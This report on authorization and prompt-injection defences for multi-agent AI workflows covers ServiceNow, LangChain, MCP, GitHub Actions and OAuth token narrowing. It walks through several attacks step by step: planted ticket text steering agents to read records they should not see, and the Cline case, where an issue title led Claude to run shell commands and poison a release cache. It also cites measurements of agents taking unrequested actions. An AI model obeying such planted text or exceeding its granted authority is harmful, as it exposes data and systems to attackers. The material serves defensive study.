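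Even a well-designed field can contain a false value. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection and give the example of an attacker who supplies the values for a payment. The impostor's request to change an email address would also fit into a form, so the records step still has to check who owns the account.

Forms take work to design, and each new kind of request needs a new form or has to go to a person. Forms also conflict with ServiceNow's agent discovery, because nobody can write a form in advance for a hand-off that the platform creates during a run. A builder who uses forms has to decide beforehand which agents work together and what they exchange.

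The results from Ding and colleagues suggest another drawback of using a form. It removes context that might have helped the receiving model notice that something was wrong. In a test on 80 tasks, the orchestrator refused 15 when it had to hand over each task in one piece, but only 5 when it split them into very small steps. Sending the original request along with the form would restore the context, but it would also bring back the planted text. It is usually better to accept the loss of context and have ordinary software, not a model, check the fields. This gives up little protection, because Sonnet caused harm in 73% of the tasks even when it had the whole request.

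### Keeping the reading agent away from powerful tools

Common advice to builders is to separate the agent that reads outside text from the one that can change things. That separation has to cover what the agents can say to each other as well as their tools. In AppOmni's test, one agent read the ticket and a second had the tool to update it, but this did not help because the first could ask the second for anything.

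*Twin Agent* (2026) compares designs that do this. In one, Dual Agent, a quarantined agent analyses untrusted data but cannot send anything to the privileged agent that takes the actions. On ServiceNow, the quarantined agent would summarise the ticket on the administrator's screen but could not enlist the record management agent, so the attack would fail even if the planted text completely misled the quarantined agent.

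The obvious drawback is that no action can depend on the ticket's contents. The administrator would have to enter the category herself. At the help desk, the intake agent could not pass on a customer's new address, though passing on such details is most of the reason to have an intake agent. A builder can restore some of this ability with a form that lets through a few harmless values. Anyone who acts on the summary should also remember that the attacker may have influenced it.

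CaMeL, another design in the comparison, relies mainly on having the agent plan its steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted data. If the administrator asks for a summary of INC0000002, the agent plans to read that ticket and summarise it. It reads the planted text only after the plan is made, so the text can't add a step that opens INC0000001.

Planning first works well when the user's request determines the steps, but less well for a help desk, where nobody knows what to do until an agent has read the ticket. One compromise is to write a fixed plan for each common kind of ticket and let the model only choose among them. A planted instruction could then lead the model to choose the wrong plan, but not to create a new one. The intake agent could no longer handle unusual tickets, so these would go to a person.

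The value of protection depends partly on the risk without it. In the Twin Agent comparison, an unprotected agent using GPT-5.2 completed 95% of customer-management and finance tasks and followed the planted instruction in 10% of attacks. The comparison used only 60 tasks, but a 10% attack success rate is too high for an inbox that anyone can write to.

### Tracking where text came from

The third approach is to record who wrote each piece of text and keep that record with it as it moves between agents. Software outside the model then uses the record to decide what the agents may do. In the ServiceNow case it could work like this:

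1. When an agent reads INC0000002, the software labels the description with its author, the ordinary user.
2. Everything the agent writes afterwards gets the same label, because nobody can tell which parts of its output the description influenced.
3. When the record management agent tries to open INC0000001, the software checks the rights of both the administrator and the ordinary user. The ordinary user may not read that ticket, so the software refuses.
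4. If the agent somehow obtained the text anyway, a second check would stop it from copying the text into a ticket that the ordinary user can read.

Of the three approaches, only this one directly addresses the failure on ServiceNow, where nobody checked the rights of the person whose instructions the agents were following. It also does not depend on recognising malicious text, so it would work equally well against a politely worded request.

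The labels have to control what the tools can do, because a label that is only part of the text leaves that decision to the model. Triedman and colleagues list several possible defences of this kind, such as tagging agents' replies or letting authorised users sign sensitive commands, but did not test them. Lupinacci and colleagues consider tags insufficient on their own.

The main drawback is that labels spread. Once an agent has read a stranger's ticket, everything it does in that conversation counts as influenced by the stranger. If the administrator then asks it to compare the ticket with INC0000001, the software refuses that reasonable request too. A company can let people override refusals, but people who have to do so all day will stop reading the refusal messages. The labels also disappear when text passes through an application that doesn't support them, such as a spreadsheet or an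 email account.

A builder can get part of the benefit without a full tracking system. A fixed step can take the author's identity from the ticket's record, where the software entered it, and pass it to the records step in a separate field. The records step then looks up only what that author is allowed to see. On ServiceNow, this would have blocked access to INC0000001, whatever the description contained.

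The same limit would protect the help desk's customers, but only if the author is reliably identified. An email address may be enough for a question about opening hours, while a change to the account should wait until the customer has logged in.

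## Permissions in agent workflows written as code

Visual workflow platforms have their own settings for credentials, sharing and callers, which a builder can start from if she wants the records step to open only the ticket author's record. A code framework such as LangGraph has hardly any of these settings. The builder writes a program, often in Python, that enforces only the limits she puts into it.

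### One program, one set of keys

Suppose the help desk's three agents are parts of one Python program on a company server. The program needs a password for the customer database and a key for the mailbox. Programmers commonly put such secrets in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and any code inside it can read. The intake agent's code and any library the program has loaded can therefore use the mail key, whereas on a canvas that key belongs to the mail step.

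The code gives the model access to tools but not to the keys. But if one of those tools runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), a planted instruction can make the model use it to print every key in the program, including keys for agents that never handled the ticket.

The program usually runs under one operating-system account and logs in to the database with one database account. As with any shared service account, the database's log does not show who asked for a change unless the programmer passes that person's identity along.

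Workflows written as code also have no sharing screen. Anyone who can edit the repository, which holds the code and its history, can change what the agents do, and anyone who can administer the server can probably read the keys. A reviewer has to check both access lists, and the builder may control neither.

Code does have some advantages. A reviewer can read every step and see who changed it, and the builder can add a check anywhere. She can also run each agent as a separate program, under its own account and with only its own key. This takes more maintenance, but an attacker who fools the intake agent can then send mail only if the mail program accepts a request from that agent.

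### A list of tools is not a set of permissions

Code frameworks do let the builder choose which tools each agent has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether they also check what an agent does with those tools. The study covers the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, of a similar framework called LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. In LangChain, a tool call goes through four steps:

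1. The model writes the name of a tool and a value for each argument, such as an amount and an account number.
2. The framework looks up the name in the agent's list of tools.
3. In most cases it checks the form of the arguments, for instance that the amount is a number.
4. It runs the tool.

The framework never checks whether this user may send this amount to this account. The builder can attach functions that run whenever a tool is called, but they only observe the call and can't be relied on to stop it. LlamaIndex works much like this. If the model requests a tool that isn't on the list, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and raises no alarm. Stripe's toolkit lets the builder restrict the actions and the key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may check more.

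To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a prepared model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a mock payment system, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. Because the output was prepared, these tests don't measure how often a model would make such a request.

### Eight requirements and four frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, set a more demanding test. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can still do only what someone delegated to it. From this they derive eight requirements, which they apply to LangGraph, to two other frameworks for connecting agents, CrewAI and AutoGen, and to MCP's authorization rules. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. MCP's rules did better:

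| Requirement | Does MCP meet it? |
|---|---|
| Software can trace every agent's authority back to a person who granted it | Partly |
| An agent can pass on less authority than it has, but never more | No |
| A stolen token is useless to anyone except the program that received it | Partly |
| Tokens expire soon | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| When someone withdraws authority, it promptly stops working everywhere | Partly |
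| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to the chain of delegation behind it | No |
| Ordinary software, not the model, decides what an agent may do | Partly |

Three of the MCP ratings are doubtful because a second table in the same paper contradicts them. In the second table, MCP gets no credit for changing keys or withdrawing authority, and partial credit for the log. Dantuluri and Sundi do not explain the difference.

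Of the four, they tested only LangGraph. They ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model, and the tool step carried out calls outside the agent's task. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. They also built a "default runtime" that gives every agent the same powerful key and lets the model decide how to use it. All four of their attacks succeeded against it, but this proves little, since they designed it without any of the eight protections.

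Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that performs the checks they find missing, and the paper describes it. They also built a broker, a program between agents and tools, and say it meets all eight requirements. Their finding on LangGraph is still probably right, because Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion by a different method and anyone can check it in the public code. Mellafe Zuvic also proposes a remedy, ScopeGate, but publishes it as open-source software.

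The frameworks can reasonably be defended because, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, none of the three is presented as an authorization system. LangGraph's developers cannot know who owns which account or how large a refund a clerk may approve, so someone has to write those rules for each application. Mellafe Zuvic likewise treats the gap as something to harden, not as a security flaw in the frameworks. A score of zero out of eight means that a builder starts with nothing, but it is weak evidence about the applications that careful builders have finished.

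The defaults are harder to defend, because a program whose builder decided to allow every call looks the same as one whose builder never thought about it. A framework could instead refuse to run any tool that changes data until the builder has attached a rule to it, even one that allows everything. A reviewer could then see that the builder had made a decision.

### MCP's authorization rules

MCP scores higher because its rules build on OAuth, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and applies the rules only to servers that agents reach over the web. A server running on the same computer as the agent should instead take its credentials from the environment, so it can end up sharing keys in the way described above.

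A program that requests a token must name the server it is for, and a server that follows the rules rejects tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on a token it has received. If the help desk's records server needs data from a billing system, it must get a separate token for that system. Someone who steals a token for the mail server therefore cannot use it at the records server but can still use it to send mail, which is why Dantuluri and Sundi give only partial credit for theft.

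Their "yes" for short-lived tokens is generous. The specification says that providers "should" issue them, which is a recommendation.

An agent's permissions can also grow during a long task. When its token lacks a scope, the server replies with the scopes the request needs, and the agent's software can apply for a new token that adds them to the old ones. The provider still has to approve this and may ask the user. Under the rules, the software is supposed to keep the earlier scopes, so an agent that needed permission to delete one file may still have it several steps later.

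Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's scopes as coarse. The specification does let a server base the required scope on the values in a request, so a payment server could require an extra scope for refunds above €100, but servers don't have to do this.

The latest revision of MCP, from July 2026, makes six refinements to authorization but adds no fundamentally new concepts, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026). One refinement requires the agent's software to check which provider sent a login response, if the response names the provider, so that a malicious provider cannot pose as an honest one.

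Practice lags well behind the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live servers offered tools without any login. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw in its login. Before connecting an agent to an MCP server, a builder should try calling the server without a token.

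### Agents in build pipelines

Many programmers already write workflows as code with GitHub Actions. It runs scripts when something happens in a repository on GitHub, a service for storing and discussing code, such as when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request). Teams use these workflows to test and publish software, so some of the workflows hold the keys for publishing it. Lately teams have added agents that sort issues, review proposed changes or write code.

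Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public repository. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that agents in such repositories commonly have a GitHub token and that many start on events any account can trigger. An issue can also contain text that GitHub's website does not display but an agent receives, so a maintainer may see a harmless bug report without seeing an instruction added for her agent.

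*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes two routes from an issue to a harmful action. In one, the issue's text enters the agent's prompt and the agent misuses its own tools. In the other, the agent only writes a reply, such as a list of labels, and a later script puts that reply into a command. An agent without tools can still do damage by the second route, so the script should accept only labels from a fixed list.

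#### The Cline case

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up such a workflow in December 2025. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that Claude, Anthropic's model, read each new issue and could run shell commands, whoever had opened the issue. The workflow's GitHub token was narrow: it could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The way around this was the cache, a store of files that workflows keep so that later runs go faster. An attack would work like this:

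1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title.
2. Claude follows them and runs the attacker's commands on the temporary machine that GitHub provides for the workflow.
3. The commands fill the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine files, which it does above 10 GB. They then store altered files under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow expects.
4. The release workflow loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, with access to the keys for publishing Cline's software.

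Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the workflow within half an hour. While replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the token Cline had left active to publish an altered version of the program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate program they had not asked for. Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had taken user data.

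Cline's account is good evidence that the route was open and that someone misused the token, because a company gains nothing by admitting either. It is weaker evidence of how that person got the token, since Cline doesn't identify an issue used in the attack. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the person "reportedly" used prompt injection, and quotes Khan as having tested the attack on a copy of the repository. Prompt injection followed by an altered cache is still the most likely explanation.

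The agent in the triage workflow could affect other workflows through the commands it ran. A reviewer who looked only at the token's permissions would have missed this and judged the workflow fairly safe.

#### GitHub's permission settings

GitHub Actions creates a new token for each job (a group of steps that run together), and the token expires when the job ends. GitHub (2021) introduced a `permissions` setting for the token, and any permission the builder doesn't list is set to "none". The setting applies to every action and command in the job that uses the token, so a builder should give the agent its own job. GitHub (2023) announced that the token would be read-only by default for new organizations, but older ones kept their existing default, which was often read and write access.

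Several other controls bear on the Cline case:

| Control | What it does | Would it have stopped the attack on Cline? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only cache | Workflows that outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main branch's cache | Yes, at step 3 |
| Workflow execution protections | Administrators list who may start workflows, and through which events | Only by barring strangers, whose issues the agent was there to sort |
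| `persist-credentials: false` | Keeps the GitHub token out of a file that the agent can read | No, the attack did not need that token |
| Trusted publishing | Replaces the long-lived publishing key with proof of which workflow is running | Partly: no key to steal and use later, but code in the release workflow might still publish |

The first of these is automatic. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) dates from June, four months after the attack. The execution protections are now generally available, and a separate `cache-mode` setting lets builders restrict the cache for a single workflow or job. *GitInject* (2026) recommends the third control after an attack in which an agent could read the token from that file. It also recommends letting only members or owners trigger an agent through comments. This restriction suits an assistant for the team better than one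 that sorts public bug reports. Cline has switched to trusted publishing and says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

GitHub's own product for running agents in pipelines, Agentic Workflows, is designed on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "don't trust agents with secrets" among its principles. By default, the agent has read-only permissions and can only request a change, such as a comment on an issue. A separate job with the necessary permission then makes the change if it is within the limits the builder set. This is the same idea as passing fixed fields between agents, except that the platform defines the fields.

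### A check between the model and the tool

A builder can do something similar in any code framework by sending every tool call through one function. The function below checks the user, the agent, the action and the value of each argument. Its example rule is for a help desk agent that issues refunds.

```
function call_tool(session, action, args):
    try:
        rule = POLICY[session.agent][action]      # no entry: error
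        if action not in rights_of(session.user):
            return refuse("user lacks this right")
        if names(args) != names(rule):
            return refuse("missing or unexpected argument")
        for name in names(args):
            if not rule[name](args[name], session):
                return refuse("value not allowed: " + name)
    catch any error:
        return refuse("no rule, or a check failed")
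    return TOOLS[action](args)

POLICY["refund_agent"]["issue_refund"] = {
    order:  (v, session) -> owner_of(v) == session.user,
    amount: (v, session) -> is_number(v) and 0 < v <= 50 }
```

The model supplies only `action` and `args`. The program fills in `session` from the customer's login and its own record of which agent is running, so planted text cannot change either. If a ticket leads the agent to try to refund someone else's order, the function rejects the call because the order belongs to another customer. If the agent tries to create a staff account, the function finds no rule for that action and rejects it too. The refund tool has no argument for the destination and always refunds the original card, so an attacker cannot redirect the money. A ticket that arrives by email has no logged-in user, so the function rejects the refund until the customer logs in.

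Builders should write permission rules that define what is allowed and refuse everything else. An early version of ScopeGate refused amounts above a ceiling but let through NaN ("not a number"), because a computer treats "NaN is greater than 50" as false. Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed the mistake. Lists of forbidden shell commands fail for a related reason. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass.

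An agent with a shell tool can bypass the checking function. If the payment key is in the program's environment, the agent can run a command that uses the key to contact the payment service directly. The key has to be kept where only the checking function can reach it, for instance in a separate program that runs under another account.

Mellafe Zuvic also excludes policy rules that a model writes, whether before or during a run, so a team that lets a coding agent maintain its policy file would break this condition. People make mistakes when writing policies too, and according to Rashidi, none of the enforcement methods in the 39 papers he surveyed deals with errors in the policy itself.

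This function checks each call separately, so an agent could issue the same €50 refund ten times. ScopeGate reduces that risk by requiring a unique key for each payment, which lets the payment service recognise a repeat. Other systems check each call against earlier events. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one of them, SEAgent, tracks how information moves between agents and tools and has blocked a confused deputy attack involving several agents.

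ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls by a model that could read ScopeGate's reasons for refusing. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These results are encouraging but limited, because the tests were small and Mellafe Zuvic both built and tested the software. Rashidi cites another system, the Open Agent Passport, which cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy.

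### Why an instruction in the prompt is no substitute

Telling the refund agent, "Never refund an order that belongs to another customer," would be much easier but would not reliably prevent such refunds. The model would usually comply, but its input would also contain the attacker's text, and it might follow that instead.

How often that happens varies widely between models. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models and counted how often each attempted an unauthorized action after reading planted text that presented the action as part of the user's task. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 leading ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the leading models, never attempted the action, while GPT-4o mini did every time. The wording of the planted text also affected the rate. Mistral Large attempted the action in 3% of cases when the text was crude and in 46% when it fitted the task. The planted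 texts all came from one author's collection, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real help desk.

A model can also overstep without an attacker. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases. An instruction may reduce that figure, but it cannot block a call once the model issues it.

The instruction is still worth including. If the prompt states the €50 limit, the agent can tell a customer that a colleague has to handle a larger refund. Otherwise, it might call the function, be refused and try again. But the builder has to retest the instruction's effect after every change to the model or prompt, whereas the function will refuse an €80 refund whichever model requests it.

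## Narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another

A function that checks every refund limits what one agent can do with its own tools, but when that agent hands part of a job to another, the second agent often has its own authority. An n8n workflow called by another workflow normally logs in with its own stored credentials, and a connected agent in Copilot Studio may send email from its builder's mailbox. Builders often connect agents because one can do something the other can't, so a chain can gain authority as it gets longer.

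Security researchers recommend the opposite rule, that authority may only shrink at each hand-off. If cap(n) is the set of actions that the nth agent in a chain may take, the rule is:

cap(n+1) ⊆ cap(n)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". An action here is an operation on a particular thing, such as updating the record of laptop 318. Because the rule applies at every step, the tenth agent in a chain can do nothing that the first could not. South calls this "scope attenuation". The rule should also cover time, so that no agent's authority outlasts that of the agent that delegated it.

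If the called agent has its own account, the rule limits the agent to actions that both the account and the caller's grant allow. ServiceNow's role masking sets a similar limit.

An agent that can delegate only permissions it holds can still delegate all of them, so someone has to choose a smaller set for each task. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that select the scope by comparing its meaning with the task, which may involve a model. An attacker who misleads that model could get a scope wider than the task needs, but never wider than the caller's.

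### A laptop record in three hops

Suppose Priya, who works in IT support, asks a coordinator agent to handle the day's equipment tickets. For 60 minutes, she lets it read tickets and both read and update asset records (the company's list of laptops and other equipment). The coordinator passes the tickets to a ticket agent. One ticket reports that laptop 318 has moved to another office, so the ticket agent asks an inventory agent to correct the record.

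| Agent | What it may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read tickets; read and update all asset records | 60 minutes |
| Ticket agent | Read tickets; update all asset records | 10 minutes |
| Inventory agent | Update the record of laptop 318 | 2 minutes |

If the company has 500 tickets and 2,000 assets, the coordinator can take 500 + 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,500 different actions. The ticket agent can take 2,500, and the inventory agent can take one. If the coordinator starts the ticket agent in the 55th minute, the ticket agent gets five minutes instead of ten.

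Giving all three agents the same token is easier, but it would let the inventory agent take all 4,500 actions for the rest of the hour when it needs only one. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft of good practice from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, calls it an "anti-pattern" for a tool to forward a token it has received. Each program that handles the token is another place where someone can steal it.

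### Exchanging a token for a smaller one

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way for a program to trade one token for another. The standard's number is RFC 8693. In the laptop example it could work like this:

1. The ticket agent sends its token to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens. It adds a second token that identifies the inventory agent.
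2. It names the service where the inventory agent will use the new token, and the scope that the inventory agent needs.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token for the inventory agent.

In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
{ "sub":   "priya",
  "aud":   "inventory-service",
  "scope": "update:laptop-318",
  "exp":   "10:07",
  "act": { "sub": "inventory-agent",
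           "act": { "sub": "ticket-agent",
                    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }}}}
```

The first `sub` is the person the agents are working for, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is when the token expires. The outermost `act` identifies the agent acting now, and the nested ones identify the agents before it.

A service can't use this history to decide whether to allow a request. Jones and colleagues state that earlier actors are "informational only" and that a service must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields. If the coordinator were a public chatbot that the inventory service's owner did not trust, a service that follows the standard could not refuse the update for that reason. The owner would have to put the restriction in the authorization server's policy, so that the server refuses the exchange. A token can help by including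 a `may_act` field, which names who may act for the user next.

Token exchange also does not guarantee that authority shrinks. The agent doesn't have to request a particular scope, and Jones and colleagues leave the contents of the new token largely to the server's policy. A builder who relies on token exchange should check three things:

- The server must refuse to issue more than the old token allowed.
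- The request should identify the acting agent. Without that second token, the new one names only Priya, and the service can't distinguish the agent from her.
- One token should cover one service. A token for several services grants every listed scope at every one of them. If the ticket system and the inventory both call their scopes "read" and "update", a single token meant for reading tickets and updating assets would also allow the agent to update tickets and read assets.

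### Tokens that work for only one program

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A holder-bound token works only with a private key that one program holds, so someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it. Dantuluri and Sundi list two standards for binding tokens this way. With mutual TLS (RFC 8705), the program proves that it has the key when it opens an encrypted connection. With DPoP (RFC 9449), it signs a short proof for each request.

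Binding also makes it harder to pass tokens along carelessly. The inventory agent can't use the ticket agent's token because it lacks the key, so the ticket agent has to request a new token, which the authorization server can narrow.

Holder-bound tokens don't protect against an attacker who takes over the program itself, because the key is there too. They also do little for agents that run in one program and can read each other's keys. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) recommend holder-bound tokens in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, a draft standard for requests that cross company boundaries, but acknowledge that most deployed tokens are still bearer tokens.

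### Restrictions that nobody can remove

With token exchange, agents have to contact the authorization server at every hand-off. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder add a restriction without contacting anyone, and no later holder can remove it. The format relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key.

1. The inventory service has a secret key k. It issues a token with an identifier, id, and the code s₀ = HMAC(k, id).
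2. The ticket agent adds the restriction c₁, "only laptop 318". It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on id, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀.
3. The inventory agent could add a further restriction c₂, "before 10:07", by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).
4. When the service receives the token, it recomputes the codes from k and the listed restrictions. If the final code matches, it checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

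To remove the restriction "only laptop 318" or change it to "all laptops", the inventory agent would need s₀, which it can't derive from s₁. Biscuit, a newer format, achieves much the same with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without having a secret it could also use to create one.

South recommends token exchange where one organisation manages everything, because it keeps policy in one place and simplifies revocation, though it adds some delay. Macaroons and Biscuits suit looser networks of agents. But a macaroon is normally a bearer token unless one of its restrictions ties it to a holder, and it is harder to revoke because the issuer may not know restricted copies exist.

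### Revocation down the chain

If Priya notices a mistake and cancels the coordinator's access, the other two agents may keep working. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and they leave it to each deployment to pass on revocations.

Short lifetimes limit the damage. In Priya's case, the ticket agent and anything it has delegated to can continue for at most ten minutes, because no token may outlast the one it came from. A single shared token has the advantage that cancelling it stops all the agents at once, provided that the services check whether it is still valid. Short lifetimes also force agents to renew their tokens during longer jobs. If the ticket agent waits an hour for a colleague's answer, its token will have expired by then.

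Services can also notify each other when someone withdraws access. South points to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which defines how to send such messages. A related standard, CAEP, defines eight types of event, such as a revoked session or a changed credential. In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026) reports that implementers still had many choices to make, and that a profile narrowing these choices was due for a vote in September and October 2026. DeCock works for Duende, which sells identity software.

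South calls revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents restrict without contacting the issuer, and suggests limiting the number of uses instead. The inventory agent needs to make only one update, so a single-use token would be enough, but the service would have to keep a record of the tokens it has already accepted.

Withdrawing permission is harder still when an agent serves several people. If Priya and a colleague have both delegated work to the inventory agent, withdrawing Priya's permission should not interrupt the colleague's job. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, VERA, that keeps a map of who delegated to whom and cuts off a shared agent only when no valid delegation path to it remains.

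### What narrowing stops and what it doesn't

Three things might go wrong in Priya's workflow:

| Event | All agents share the coordinator's token | Each agent has a narrowed, holder-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the inventory agent try to read every asset record | The service allows it | The service refuses |
| Someone copies the inventory agent's token from a log | It works from any computer for the rest of the hour | It does not work without the key |
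| A false ticket leads the agents to mark laptop 318 as scrapped | The service allows it | The service allows it |

The service refuses to let the inventory agent read every record, even though Priya may, because the agent's token doesn't include that right. This protection was missing in AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow, where every agent had the administrator's full rights.

Narrowing authority does not prevent agents from acting on a false ticket, because the resulting request can still fall within the grant. Suppose an employee who wants to keep laptop 318 falsely reports that it is beyond repair. The ticket agent believes the report and asks for a token to update that laptop's record. The inventory agent makes the update within the two minutes the token allows. Because the token covers only that record, the damage is limited to one laptop.

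A narrower grant would help somewhat. If the inventory agent could change only a laptop's location, it couldn't mark one as scrapped, though it could still record a false location. Transaction tokens, another draft standard, are narrower still. According to the AI-Auth draft, each token covers one transaction with particular details, such as the amount of a payment, so nobody can reuse it with a different amount. But if the attacker's false information was already there when the server issued the token, the token will protect the wrong details from change.

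The ticket agent remains the weak point in this chain. It reads text that any employee can write, and it has permission to update any of the 2,000 assets for ten minutes. A planted instruction could make it request a token for laptop 319, then 320 and so on, and each request would comply with the rule. The coordinator could reduce this risk by delegating one ticket at a time, with permission to update only the asset that ticket concerns. Ordinary software would have to take the asset number from a reliable record, such as the list of equipment assigned to the ticket's author, rather than from the ticket's text.

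### A broker that enforces the rule

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, which sits between agents and their tools, combines most of these techniques in about 160 lines of Python. Each agent has its own identity. At every hand-off, the broker issues a new token that is narrower than the old one, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker also checks every tool call, and when someone revokes a token, the broker rejects every token derived from it.

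The main experiment simulated 2,000 chains of delegation in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. It measured how many actions were available to an attacker who had taken over the last agent. When the agents shared one powerful token, the attacker could take all 8,100 actions in every case, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker.

Both numbers follow largely from the design. The shared token covered everything, so an attacker who had it could do everything. The broker allowed only the task that the simulation had delegated, and those tasks averaged 1.5 actions. If the tasks had averaged 50 actions, the result would have been 50. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the reduction depends on how large the tasks are compared with the environment. They put more weight on the finding that the attacker's options don't increase as the company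 adds tools. This is also true by design, but it is a good reason to build a system this way. In Priya's company, the inventory agent can update one record whether there are 2,000 assets or 20,000.

The experiment is better understood as a check that the program works as designed. Other tests served the same purpose. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use a token derived from a revoked one. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, as any sound signature scheme should. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, but Dantuluri and Sundi report that the design assumes an attacker cannot do this.

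They also report that the broker blocked a confused deputy attack. That attack presumably fell outside the grant, because a broker that compares a request with a grant can't detect an unintended use that falls within it, such as the false ticket about laptop 318.

In a small test program on a laptop, a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and issuing a new token took about 5.4. Reaching a broker on a separate server over the network would usually add far more time than that, but still little compared with the time a language model takes to respond. Delay is therefore a weak objection to checking every call. Running the broker and maintaining an identity for every agent is likely to be the larger burden.

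None of these tests involved a model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to LangGraph or the other frameworks. They have not released its code, so others can't repeat the measurements. A company would also have to translate its real tools into the broker's simple list of actions, and a mistake in that translation could give an agent more authority than intended.

### Why there is no standard for longer chains

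Within one company, all services can trust the same authorization server, which sees every exchange. This no longer works when a chain crosses into another company. Suppose the inventory agent asks an agent at the laptop's manufacturer to arrange a repair. The manufacturer might want to know who originally requested it, which agents handled the request and what each was allowed to do.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues' draft covers part of this. The first company's authorization server issues a signed grant addressed to the manufacturer's server, which checks the signature and issues its own token. Under the draft, servers are to verify that the requested scopes don't exceed those of the original token. As of August 2026, the draft had been approved and was awaiting publication. According to an IETF notice, it has many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an identity server.

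The two companies have to establish trust in advance, usually by exchanging keys. They also have to agree on what the information in the grant means, because the draft does not define its format. The first company can protect its privacy by removing details the manufacturer doesn't need, but this may hide some of the agents involved. The manufacturer therefore has to trust the first company's account of the chain.

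*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes a new field to record the delegation chain and its limits. According to the paper, the existing record of actors shows who took part but not what limits applied at each hop, and the authorization server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work.

Several other proposals address the same problem, all of them individual submissions and none a standard. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offer six ways to preserve and check the list of actors, which differ in how much of the list they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes that all token types describe actors in the same way, and McGuinness's companion draft adds receipts for earlier hops. Kumar (2026), in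 *DAAP*, combines holder-bound tokens with token exchange that narrows authority.

By the summer of 2026, the people who would have to choose between the competing proposals had not agreed on the problem. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a meeting on 1 June at which George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents in six months, seven of them on delegation, and called the number overwhelming. Bjorn Hjelm complained that there were many solutions but no agreement on what they should solve. Dick Hardt, an editor of OAuth 2.1, doubted that OAuth has the right foundation and supported AAuth, a new protocol with three deployments at the time. Pieter Kasselman expected some of the longer-term changes to take nearly a decade.

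The IETF plans to work on this. In May, IESG's *WG Review* (2026), a notice from the IETF's steering group, proposed adding "complex delegation" for automated agents to the OAuth group's programme. It set a target date of December 2026 for transaction tokens but none for the delegation work. A separate IETF group has adopted the good-practice draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which is based on existing standards instead of a new protocol.

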